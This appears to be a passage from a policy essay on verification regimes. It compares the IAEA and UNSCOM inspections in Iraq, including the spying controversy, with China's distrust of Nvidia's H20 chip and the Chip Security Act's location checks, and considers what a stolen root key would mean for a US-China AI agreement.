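In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear work, and the Council created UNSCOM to handle the rest and assist the IAEA. On 18 April Iraq denied having any material that could be used in a nuclear weapon.

The first IAEA team arrived in May and quickly located most of the declared nuclear fuel, some of which Iraq had moved during the bombing and buried in farmland. The old safeguards had worked in this narrow sense. But Thorne, who led a later team, recounts that the other buildings at Tuwaitha were stripped bare, with signs that Iraq had burned records and scattered debris to hide earlier work. Iraq said it made transformers at another site, Tarmiya, but the electricity supply there was far too large for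 that.

Governments then supplied the intelligence that the inspectors lacked. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs just after the team had left. Veterans of America's wartime atomic bomb project studied photographs of Tarmiya, and other information pointed to an enrichment method that separates uranium with huge magnets, which is what the discs were.

In June a second team tried to reach the equipment at a military camp, but Iraq kept the team out for three days and the equipment disappeared. The inspectors then arrived at another camp without warning. While guards argued with them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Other inspectors chased it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment.

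On 7 July Iraq admitted to three methods of enriching uranium. Its declaration also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. In September inspectors seized documents about bomb design, and Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for days to stop them leaving with the papers. The following month Iraq acknowledged that it had done research on nuclear weapons.

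Inspectors succeeded in 1991 because they could go anywhere without notice and because governments told them where to look. UNSCOM's dependence on those governments later caused it trouble.

### Stronger powers and the states that refused them

The IAEA's members responded to the failure by giving the agency more information and access. In 1992 they changed what states had to report about the design of nuclear facilities, and when. In 1993 they agreed on voluntary reporting of nuclear exports. Other changes needed new legal authority, so the agency drafted the Model Additional Protocol, which its board approved in May 1997.

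A state that adopts the protocol must describe its wider nuclear industry and future plans as well as its nuclear material. Inspectors may enter every building on a nuclear site, and may go elsewhere in the country to resolve a question or inconsistency. They may collect environmental samples outside declared facilities. These rules would probably have given inspectors access to the rest of Tuwaitha.

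Meanwhile, in May 1995, the treaty's members extended it indefinitely, before they had finished repairing the safeguards. Its original term was 25 years, so governments that had lost faith in it could have let it lapse or agreed only to a short extension. The nuclear powers had also made promises about disarmament, so the response to Iraq does not fully explain the vote. But a serious failure of verification had clearly not turned most governments against the treaty.

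Rosenthal and colleagues credit the protocol partly to American leadership, though the US government funded their study. They also note that Iraq, having lost a war, could not influence the negotiations. States can rarely rewrite rules without the participation of the state that broke them. Even so, the negotiators had to compromise. The IAEA had proposed that states report both imports and exports and that inspectors verify the reports, but the protocol requires reports only of exports, with no systematic checks.

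Each state decides whether to accept the protocol. By March 2009, 85 states without nuclear weapons had adopted it. At the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 non-nuclear-armed states had both a full safeguards agreement and the protocol in force, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47, a quarter of the total, had safeguards but no protocol. More than 27 years after the protocol was approved, these states were still under the kind of agreement that had failed in Iraq.

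Most of the holdouts had little to inspect. In 2009, only six treaty members without nuclear weapons had more than one nuclear facility and no additional protocol: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. Algeria signed one in 2018 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). Brazil has objected on principle to making a voluntary measure the standard for everyone, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament project.

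Detection can also drive a suspected cheat out of the treaty. In 1993 the IAEA demanded one of its rare special inspections in North Korea, which responded by announcing that it would withdraw. It suspended the withdrawal, but announced it again in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Iran has stayed in the treaty but limited its cooperation. Several Security Council resolutions passed between 2006 and 2010 required it to ratify the protocol, but the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) records that it did not comply with most of their provisions. Iran accepted more checks under a 2015 deal with the major powers. The United States left that deal in 2018, and Iran told the IAEA that it would stop applying the protocol from 23 February 2021, as a timeline by ABC 17 News shows. In November 2026, Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed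 while it faced military threats, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026), by the state broadcaster Press TV, reported growing calls in Iran to reconsider treaty membership after attacks on its nuclear sites.

### Eavesdropping through UNSCOM

UNSCOM depended on governments for its money, staff and equipment. Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, explains that it was funded largely by contributions, especially from Washington, until Iraqi oil money became available about two years before the scandal. It borrowed inspectors from more than 40 countries and could not check their backgrounds. At least one government besides the United States was suspected of taking advantage, as commission officials said that someone, apparently Russians,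 had warned Iraq of early inspections.

In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, and the information that followed showed how much Iraq was still hiding. UNSCOM decided to find out how Iraq moved banned weapons before inspectors arrived. The troops who moved the weapons also guarded Saddam and used the same coded radio frequencies for both jobs, so anyone who listened in to find the weapons would also learn about his security. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, says he told members of the Security Council about this overlap early that year.

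The fullest account of the eavesdropping appeared in the *Washington Post* on 8 January 1999 and relied on American and UN officials. Klevnas copied it to a mailing list in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. According to the article, inspectors carried commercial radio scanners and recorders from 1996, and the recordings went to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. In March 1998 the United States took over and installed automatic equipment that sent the signals by satellite to the National Security Agency. The United States gave the parts it considered relevant to UNSCOM's new chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, and his American deputy, but kept the rest, including material that might help to destabilise Saddam's government.

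American officials confirmed all this but argued that the extra intelligence was a bonus from legitimate work. Their argument had some merit, because UN resolutions asked member states to assist UNSCOM and Ekeus had approved the original scheme. But after March 1998 UNSCOM could not tell what the United States was withholding. The US government, which wanted Saddam overthrown, now controlled information that inspectors had been let into Iraq to collect.

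Scott Ritter, the American inspector who had suggested the scanners, told the *Boston Globe* that the United States had "bullied their way in". *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) also quotes his claim that UNSCOM had received no briefing on the results by the time he resigned in August 1998. American officials replied that they had cut off only Ritter, over security concerns. Ritter had a grievance, but an earlier memo supports part of his complaint. In September 1996, Ekeus wrote to the head of the CIA that American agencies were refusing to share data from UNSCOM's own eavesdropping missions (quoted in Gellman, *UNSCOM colluded with US*).

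On 2 March 1999 the *Post* described a separate operation that is harder to defend. In 1996 American technicians installed a system to transmit pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras, and reportedly hid antennas in it to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the interception was meant to collect information unrelated to banned weapons, and UNSCOM did not know about it. The evidence came from unnamed officials. A White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence, but would not discuss whether UNSCOM knew. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, he denied that intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had been used to change Iraq's government.

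Butler said that he had never approved assistance for any country's own purposes. Advisers to Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, told Gellman that Annan had convincing evidence of the eavesdropping, but on the day the story appeared, Annan's spokesman said that Annan had no evidence of any kind, only rumours (United Nations, *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM*, 1999). The story was true in its main points, but one adviser had told Gellman that Annan would like to see the media report the matter, and others acknowledged that the leak was partly meant to press Butler to resign.

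### Whether the spying ended the inspections

Most of the dates below come from two *Arms Control Today* articles, "UNSCOM Future Uncertain After Strikes on Iraq" and "UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament".

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August 1998 | Iraq stops weapons inspections but still allows monitoring of known sites |
| 9 September | The Security Council offers a review of Iraq's compliance once it cooperates again |
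| 31 October | Iraq stops the monitoring too |
| 14 November | Iraq backs down to avoid air strikes, and inspectors resume work four days later |
| 15 December | Butler reports that Iraq has not cooperated fully |
| 16–19 December | Inspectors leave, and the United States and Britain bomb Iraq |
| 6 January 1999 | The first detailed reports of eavesdropping appear |
| 30 January | The Council sets up a panel on the future of disarmament in Iraq |
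| 2 March | The *Post* reports the hidden antennas |
| 27 March | The panel recommends a new monitoring system |
| 17 December | The Council replaces UNSCOM |

UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors from Iraq in December 1998, before the bombing. FAIR, an American group that monitors the press, found that the *New York Times* had wrongly reported seven times that Iraq expelled them.

The newspaper reports cannot explain anything that Iraq did in 1998. Iraq's immediate complaint that October was that the Council's proposed review did not promise to lift economic sanctions. Iraq had also been obstructing inspectors since 1991, five years before any of them carried a scanner.

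The spying might have affected Iraq's cooperation with inspectors even before anyone published it. Iraq had always accused the United States of spying, and officials told the *Post* that the Iraqis may have suspected the interception, since they used code words on the radio. A government that thinks inspectors are helping an enemy find its leader has reason to obstruct them even if it has no weapons left to hide. A government that still has weapons would obstruct them in much the same way. There is no good way to tell these motives apart without records of what Saddam and his advisers knew.

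Iraq's supporters on the Security Council had also turned against UNSCOM before January. Crossette writes that Russia and France were pressing in late 1997 to end active disarmament. On the night the bombing began, Russia's ambassador, Sergei Lavrov, accused Butler of having "grossly abused his authority", and China's ambassador called his role dishonourable, according to a United Nations (1998) summary of the debate. The Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Quieter on Iraq as Security Council Begins Consultations* reports that within days Russia and France were trying to reshape or dissolve UNSCOM.

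They objected mainly to Butler's report. The IAEA had judged Iraq's cooperation over the same weeks sufficient for its own work. The United States and Britain had ordered their attack on 13 December, two days before Butler submitted his findings, so it looked to critics as though he had written them to justify the attack. Butler denied it. In February 1999, a month after the eavesdropping stories, Lavrov still attributed Russia's loss of confidence in Butler to the December report, as quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Diplomatic Attempts Begin to Resuscitate Iraq-UN Cooperation* (1999).

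The revelations hurt UNSCOM's defenders most. Until then, the United States and Britain could insist that Iraq readmit the same inspectors. Inter Press Service observed that they could not credibly ask for this afterwards. This change may have begun slightly earlier, since Gellman had noticed signs that the American position was already softening. The spying gave UNSCOM's opponents a better justification for what they already wanted, and it probably removed any chance of UNSCOM returning.

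### A new inspectorate

The UN Security Council's panel had 20 members, 14 of them from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so its support for further inspections is no surprise. Its recommendations were more critical of past practice. The panel wanted the UN to employ inspectors directly where it could, instead of borrowing them from governments. Governments could still give inspectors intelligence, but the panel said the relationship should be "one-way only" and that nobody should use the monitoring system for purposes the Council had not approved. It also wanted monitoring to be, if anything, more intrusive than before.

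On 17 December 1999 the Council adopted resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Eleven members voted in favour, none voted against, and China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained. UNMOVIC kept the right to go anywhere in Iraq without delay. Its staff would be international civil servants, and the UN Charter forbids such staff to take instructions from any government. A group of outside commissioners would advise its chairman, and the Council had to approve his appointment and plans.

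The debate also indicates what had turned governments against UNSCOM. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq* (1999), China's ambassador called UNSCOM "infamous" and said that it had misled the Council and acted without authority. Malaysia's ambassador blamed Butler's report for the bombing and said that without it UNSCOM would still be working in Iraq. The Dutch ambassador said that UNSCOM had done an excellent job despite obstruction. Nobody in the summary mentions the eavesdropping. Diplomats may have avoided it out of tact towards the United States, and China's complaints could have included it. Still, UNSCOM's critics evidently thought their case was strong enough without raising it.

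Iraq rejected the resolution, and inspectors did not return until November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. Kelley recalls that Iraq then cooperated extensively and that the IAEA documented the absence of any nuclear programme. The United States and its allies still invaded in March 2003. The Security Council's replacement of UNSCOM was a repair, since Iraq still had to disarm and accept inspections, but inspections in Iraq were suspended for nearly four years.

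### Deceiving a verifier and misusing one

When Iraq deceived the IAEA, the obvious remedy was to inspect more closely, and every state that feared an Iraqi bomb had reason to agree. Closer inspection alone could not repair the damage from the eavesdropping, because it would have let the United States overhear more. The Council also had to restrict what the inspectors and their helpers could do. Those restrictions were useful only if Iraq believed they would be followed, and it had little reason to trust the Council's assurances.

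The panel's rule on intelligence shows that the two remedies are compatible. Under it, governments could have told inspectors about the buried magnets in 1991, but could not have used UNSCOM to collect Iraqi communications for their own purposes. A root key compromise in an AI agreement could require both remedies, since a member might steal the key to cheat, or the key's official holder might abuse it to spy.

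Iraq is an extreme case of inspection without consent. It had lost a war and was under sanctions, so at first the Security Council could force it to admit inspectors. By 1998 the Council's permanent members no longer agreed on whether to use that pressure. South Africa, by contrast, dismantled its nuclear weapons in secret and then invited the IAEA to verify that it had. Kelley reports that a few people resolved the questions about its weapons through cooperative visits, even though South Africa had destroyed most of the records. The IAEA also uses voluntary "transparency visits" in other countries to avoid the confrontation that a special inspection could cause.

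Annan, Butler and Ekeus all worried in 1999 that the spying charges would make future arms control harder to verify. The damage seems to have been limited, since dozens of governments adopted the Additional Protocol in the following decade and gave the IAEA more access, even though they knew what the United States had done through UNSCOM. They may have trusted the IAEA because it was a separate organisation with its own staff. Unlike Iraq, most of them also had no reason to think that another country would use inspections to help overthrow their leaders.

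## Nvidia's H20 and the Chip Security Act: distrust without a known compromise

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in its H20 AI chip. Iraq had similarly accused UN inspectors of spying, years before newspapers confirmed it. Nobody has published evidence of a back door in the H20, and no theft of an Nvidia root key has come to light, but China still discouraged its companies from buying the chip. Congress, meanwhile, came close to requiring checks on where exported AI chips end up. Many of the people who would judge a root key compromise have therefore already taken sides.

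### The accusation and what China then bought

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, making it weak enough to satisfy American export rules. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for it, which stopped sales. In July the administration told Nvidia it would grant the licences. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company and demanded an explanation and supporting documents.

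The regulator drew its reasons from the American debate, noting that members of Congress wanted tracking functions in exported chips and saying American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It was right about Congress, where Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act in May. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that a White House plan published in July also called for the government to explore location verification. But the bill concerned future exports, so it was not evidence that the H20, which was already on sale, contained such functions. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors.

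Chinese buying policy then changed several times. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that officials were urging companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. In September, according to the *Financial Times*, the regulator told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. President Trump announced in December that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officers had instructions to block the H200, and two weeks later that Beijing had approved a first batch.

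*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips.

### Security fears, industrial policy and bargaining

China had some reason to worry about security. A foreign government was openly discussing controls on the chips that Chinese companies relied on, and outsiders cannot easily check what a chip's firmware does. The Vodafone case in Greece had shown that intruders can use a legitimate built-in function against the equipment's users.

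But China's decisions do not follow the security risk closely. Officials discouraged one model, blocked another, and approved a third, the H200, although all three came from the same company under the same American laws. If they had believed that Nvidia's chips contained a remote switch, they would probably have removed them from sensitive data centres and refused all new ones. Perhaps they had private assurances about the H200, or considered the risk tolerable for some buyers. A simpler explanation is that the H200 was a better chip and Chinese companies needed it.

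China was also trying to build its own chip industry. Transformer cites the rise of the Chinese chip designer Cambricon and reported plans to triple the country's AI chip production in a year. Chinese officials could help such companies by steering customers away from the H20, which was not much better than the domestic alternatives. In August 2025, an account linked to Chinese state television called the H20 unsafe, but in the same passage it also made two complaints unrelated to back doors, that the chip was neither advanced nor good for the environment.

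Trade bargaining is harder to separate from the other motives. The two governments were negotiating over tariffs and export controls throughout this period, and a threat to refuse American chips was useful to China in those talks. National pride may have mattered too. The *Financial Times* reported that remarks by Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, had insulted Chinese leaders. He had said that the United States was selling China its fourth-best chip to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

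These motives can support one another. A government that fears dependence on a rival has a security reason to favour domestic suppliers, even if no imported chip is compromised. The United States had cut off H20 sales for three months without using any switch in the chip. When Congress moved to put three export-control measures into the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). That objection would apply equally to a ban without tracking.

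The H20 episode is therefore poor evidence that technical distrust alone makes a major buyer leave. It does show that a buyer can accuse a supplier of selling insecure chips without a breach. A real root key compromise would give China proof of a weakness it has already alleged, and its response might again depend on how badly it needed the chips.

### Nvidia's argument against built-in controls

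In August 2025, days after the summons, Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argued that a built-in control is a single point of failure, meaning one part whose failure defeats the whole system. A switch that lets a government disable a chip would let anyone who gained control of it do the same. The damage could spread beyond AI companies, because Nvidia's processors are also in medical scanners, traffic systems and radar equipment. The company said good security relies on "defense in depth", in which several layers of protection prevent any single flaw from bringing down a system.

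The argument is strongest against an off-switch. But even under Petrie's licensing design, where someone who stole the key could not switch chips off, lawful owners would depend on a distant authority in a way today's buyers do not.

The argument is much weaker against location verification, which was the control in the bill before Congress. Transformer reports that neither location verification nor the bill requires a kill switch or an encrypted back door, and the chips already hold the keys for signing their replies.

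The key that signs the firmware on Nvidia's chips is already a single point of failure. Location checks would give criminals little extra reason to steal that key, although they would give smugglers a reason to steal the key that certifies each chip's identity. Defence in depth is a reason for a government to add independent checks such as inspections, rather than to have no checks at all.

Nvidia cited the Clipper chip as historical proof. The company said that researchers had found flaws that could let malicious parties tamper with the software, that the system created central weaknesses, and that the mere existence of a back door undermined users' confidence. The first claim misdescribes Blaze's discovery, which let users evade wiretaps but gave outsiders no new power over anyone's telephone. The second is fair, and the third has some support, because very few people wanted the telephone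 that contained the chip. Clipper supports Nvidia's warning that customers may refuse a control, but a stolen key didn't cause its failure.

Another of Nvidia's examples, however, suggests that a serious flaw need not discredit a technology. The company praised governments and industry for responding quickly to Spectre and Meltdown, two families of hardware flaws in computer processors that researchers disclosed in 2018. Manufacturers dealt with the flaws through software updates and new designs, and people did not abandon processors. But processors are far more useful to their owners than location checks are, which limits the comparison.

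Nvidia had a commercial reason to make the argument when it did, because it had just regained permission to sell the H20 and needed to reassure Chinese customers. Transformer suggests that Nvidia saw back doors and tracking as the same problem, since foreign buyers worried about either could choose another supplier. This motive does not make the security argument wrong, but Nvidia's position did shift when its political circumstances changed.

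In 2025 Nvidia contrasted hardware controls with optional software that customers use with their knowledge and consent. That December it announced such software, called Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes it as a free service with open-source code that maps a customer's chips, monitors their health and checks their integrity cryptographically. Under a rule Nvidia announced eleven months later, foreign cloud companies will have to agree to use the tool to get Nvidia's chips, so it will no longer be optional for them.

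Nvidia changed its policy during a scandal. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company the US government was investigating over chip smuggling. American officials reportedly suspected her of links to Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him 11 days later, and he told senators that he had never had any indication of such links, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. Whatever its engineers thought of the tool, Nvidia had a strong reason to show Congress that it was acting against smuggling.

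### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Act is meant to catch chips that smugglers divert after a legal export. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), told Transformer that smugglers typically use a shell company in a country such as Malaysia to import the chips lawfully, relabel them and ship them to China. Shipments range from a handful of chips to as many as 10,000, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has too few staff to follow them all.

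Cotton introduced the bill in the Senate, and a bipartisan group including Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster sponsored a House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version 42–0 in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the committee's text. Rehman is a blogger without legal training who wants the bill strengthened, but the quoted wording is clear enough to follow.

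The bill would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that goes to or moves within a foreign country. The mechanism must provide a reliable way to check whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and regular audits at the customer's site also count. Newsroom America lists three main options: inspections of the buildings that house the chips, company statements about the chips' locations, and signals from the chips themselves. The last is the most demanding because a chip would have to report its location when it came online.

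One of these options is enough, and the department decides which. The law would not require it to rely on a root key.

In a later stage, the department would have up to two years to assess enhanced mechanisms, and then up to two more to require any it considered appropriate. If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic mechanisms would be due by December 2027 and the enhanced ones might not arrive until the end of 2030, though the department could act sooner. The original version allowed only 180 days for the basic mechanisms and one year for the assessment. It also said that the department "shall" require suitable enhancements, where the committee's text says "may". Rehman assumes that industry lobbying caused the longer deadlines.

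A separate rule would give the department a year to require reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of a forbidden destination. The rule covers evidence of attempts to disable, spoof, falsify or circumvent a mechanism, and it must allow a reasonable time to "verify or repair" one that has failed. Congress would thus be treating some failures as normal and expecting people to fix them, as a government that had planned for a breach would.

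However, the reporting rule is better suited to a broken mechanism than to a stolen root key. When a chip stops responding, it fails to confirm its location, and someone has to report that failure. But a thief with the root key can certify a false identity for the chip. The server then receives a valid signature from the expected place, so there is no failure to report until someone discovers the theft. The rule also requires companies to disclose tampering, but not to build in a spare key or keep a plan for replacing a stolen one.

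### Whether the tracking is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to which Nvidia belongs, has opposed the bill throughout. In July 2025, the SIA and TechNet, another industry group, wrote to the House committee that the tracking requirements were burdensome. They wanted a full review of feasibility and standards before any legislation, and warned that the measures could cost too much without achieving their purpose. In March 2026, the SIA called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

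Supporters answered that the technology already existed. Researchers had demonstrated location checks on Nvidia's H100, using servers rented from Google. IAPS estimated that a working system could take as little as six months and would need 100 to 500 servers, at a total cost of about $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Supporters often cite a figure of under a million dollars, which covers the firmware update. The servers would cost more, but Nvidia makes more than that in an hour. Some critics replied that major changes to a chip's architecture take two or three years. That would be a serious objection to new hardware, but not to a firmware update for chips that already have keys.

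Foster gave the most pointed reply in November 2026, saying that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could carry out the measures. He recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America, which summarises his interview with *MIT Technology Review*, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster co-sponsored the bill, so he had an interest in the claim, but Nvidia's announcement about Fleet Intelligence less than three weeks later makes it easier to believe.

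Foster may also have been addressing whether a chip can send a signed reply, while the SIA was addressing whether anyone has tested such a system against a determined state. Both could be right, but neither claim settles how precise the check would be. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is usually good enough to tell Malaysia from China but too coarse to find a particular building. The bill makes some allowance for these limits, since it asks for reliable verification only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are feasible when it becomes law.

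Opponents also argue that if foreign governments dislike tracked chips, a mandate could drive customers to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei and leave the United States with less control than before. Better engineering could not answer this objection. Transformer notes that Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale, so few customers could switch yet. But *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that some customers and countries might not accept Fleet Intelligence.

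At least one seller expects buyers to accept checks if that helps them get chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American company with a regional base in Malaysia, told Martin that new American licensing rules were slowing down honest customers there. If promising to use Fleet Intelligence would help them get approved, he said, "by all means, we're going to do it". He didn't say whether he thought the tool was secure. Buyers who accept a check to get chips might well keep running it after a key theft, as long as the American government still let them buy chips in return.

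### The defence bill in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was not law, but it was close. Its supporters had spent months trying to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting *Politico*, noted that this was the first time he had signalled support for the chip measures. Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval needed from a lawmaker and that negotiators could release the final text within days. Both chambers would still have to pass the defence bill and the president would have to sign it.

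Two other bills were part of the same deal. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. These chips are one generation ahead of the H200. The MATCH Act would restrict exports of chipmaking machines.

Some opposition remained. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, urged Congress to leave out measures that would harm the AI chip industry. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, had already persuaded Congress to drop another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defence bill. The act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, told Huang at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose it.

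The politics changed in 2026 mainly because Congress lost trust in Nvidia. Huang had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of chips being diverted, but he now told senators he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott asking whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said every exported chip should carry a tag showing which country it goes to. Evidence that the existing rules were failing had made both senators want more rules, much as Iraq's deception led the IAEA's members to demand more access. They could want this without believing that the tags would be impossible to forge.

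### Who would argue for abandonment or repair

Opponents could reuse Nvidia's 2025 statement to argue for abandoning hardware-enabled controls after a root key compromise. In it, Nvidia predicts that a central control will fail and gives a historical example. The SIA could say that it had called the technology untested, and China could say that it had warned of back doors. All three opposed these controls before any breach, so their criticism after one would not by itself show that the regime had lost a supporter.

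Nvidia would find the argument harder to make than it did in 2025. It has told Congress that Fleet Intelligence is a way to catch smugglers, so a leaked key would embarrass the company as well as the government. It would probably defend its own software, promise a new key and continue to oppose off-switches. Abandoning the tool would give senators a reason to impose something stricter.

Foster, Huizenga and Cotton would naturally argue for repairing the system after a key theft. Scott and Warren have expressed concern about China obtaining the chips, which a stolen key would increase. Some of these legislators might try to tighten the regime. Foster had already planned to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. This requirement would be much closer to the control Nvidia warned about,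 and a recent key theft would make the bill harder to pass. A legislator could reasonably support replacing the key used for location checks but oppose making a chip's operation depend on another key.

If the root key that certifies chips' identities were stolen, the Chip Security Act would have more safeguards left than a system built only on signatures. The table shows how the theft would affect each part of the Act.

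| Part of the bill | Effect of a stolen identity root key |
|---|---|
| Audits at customers' sites | Still work if auditors count the chips and check them against shipping records |
| Companies' statements about where their chips are | No direct effect, since they depend on the company's honesty |
| Signed location replies | A thief can certify false chips, unless the server has its own list of the original keys |
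| Reports of failure and tampering | Useful once someone suspects the theft, but forged replies would not trigger them |
| Government record of each chip's location and user | Still works, and helps auditors and servers to spot false chips |

The last of these is optional in the committee's text. Rehman wants it to be compulsory, partly because such records could help to verify a future treaty. They would also make it much easier to recover from a key theft, especially if Commerce recorded each chip's public key with its serial number. Servers would then not need the stolen root's certificates.

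Audits are the bill's independent check, but they also have weaknesses. The bill calls for "periodic" audits, and Rehman points out that a customer who knows when the inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. A rack of chips is much easier to move than the enrichment equipment that Iraq tried to hide. Nvidia says it will continue its own checks at customers' sites, but Congress distrusts the company, which limits the reassurance those checks can provide. The Bureau of Industry and Security would need more inspectors, most urgently in the months after a key theft, when the signed replies would be least reliable.

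If the bill passes with this structure, a key theft could lead Commerce to abandon signed replies without any vote in Congress. Commerce could meet its duty under the Act with audits and company statements instead, whereas the FCC could not drop the wiretap mandate. The law would stay in force, and officials could truthfully say they were still tracking chips, even though they no longer relied on evidence from the chips themselves.

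## What a compromise would do to an AI agreement between states

An agreement between states lasts only while each member believes that the others are complying and that it is better off staying than leaving. A root key compromise could change either belief. Congress, by contrast, could keep the Chip Security Act in force after a key theft regardless of what other countries thought of the law. No agreement to verify AI chips exists yet, and the United States and China have not said publicly that they are negotiating one.

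### The talks so far

On 20 September 2026 Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export controls. Donald Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington later that week, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

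Both governments did announce two smaller steps on 25 and 26 September. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical statements. The quoted passages do not mention verification.

Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert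 Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not say who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives few details of the guardrails. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he mentions chips only as something the United States restricts. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December.

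For now, chip verification between the US and China is mainly a research subject. On 24 November, twelve Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how the two countries could check each other's commitments. They say that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and that any practical arrangement will need more testing and the involvement of public authorities.

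The military understanding shows that rivals will make some promises about AI without announcing any way to check them. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Such a promise is easy to make if both armed forces already meant to keep people in command. By contrast, a country that limits its training of large models could lose its lead. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that states may refuse to limit themselves like this unless they can trust others to do the same. Chip checks would matter most in an agreement to limit training.

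### How much assurance a stolen key would remove

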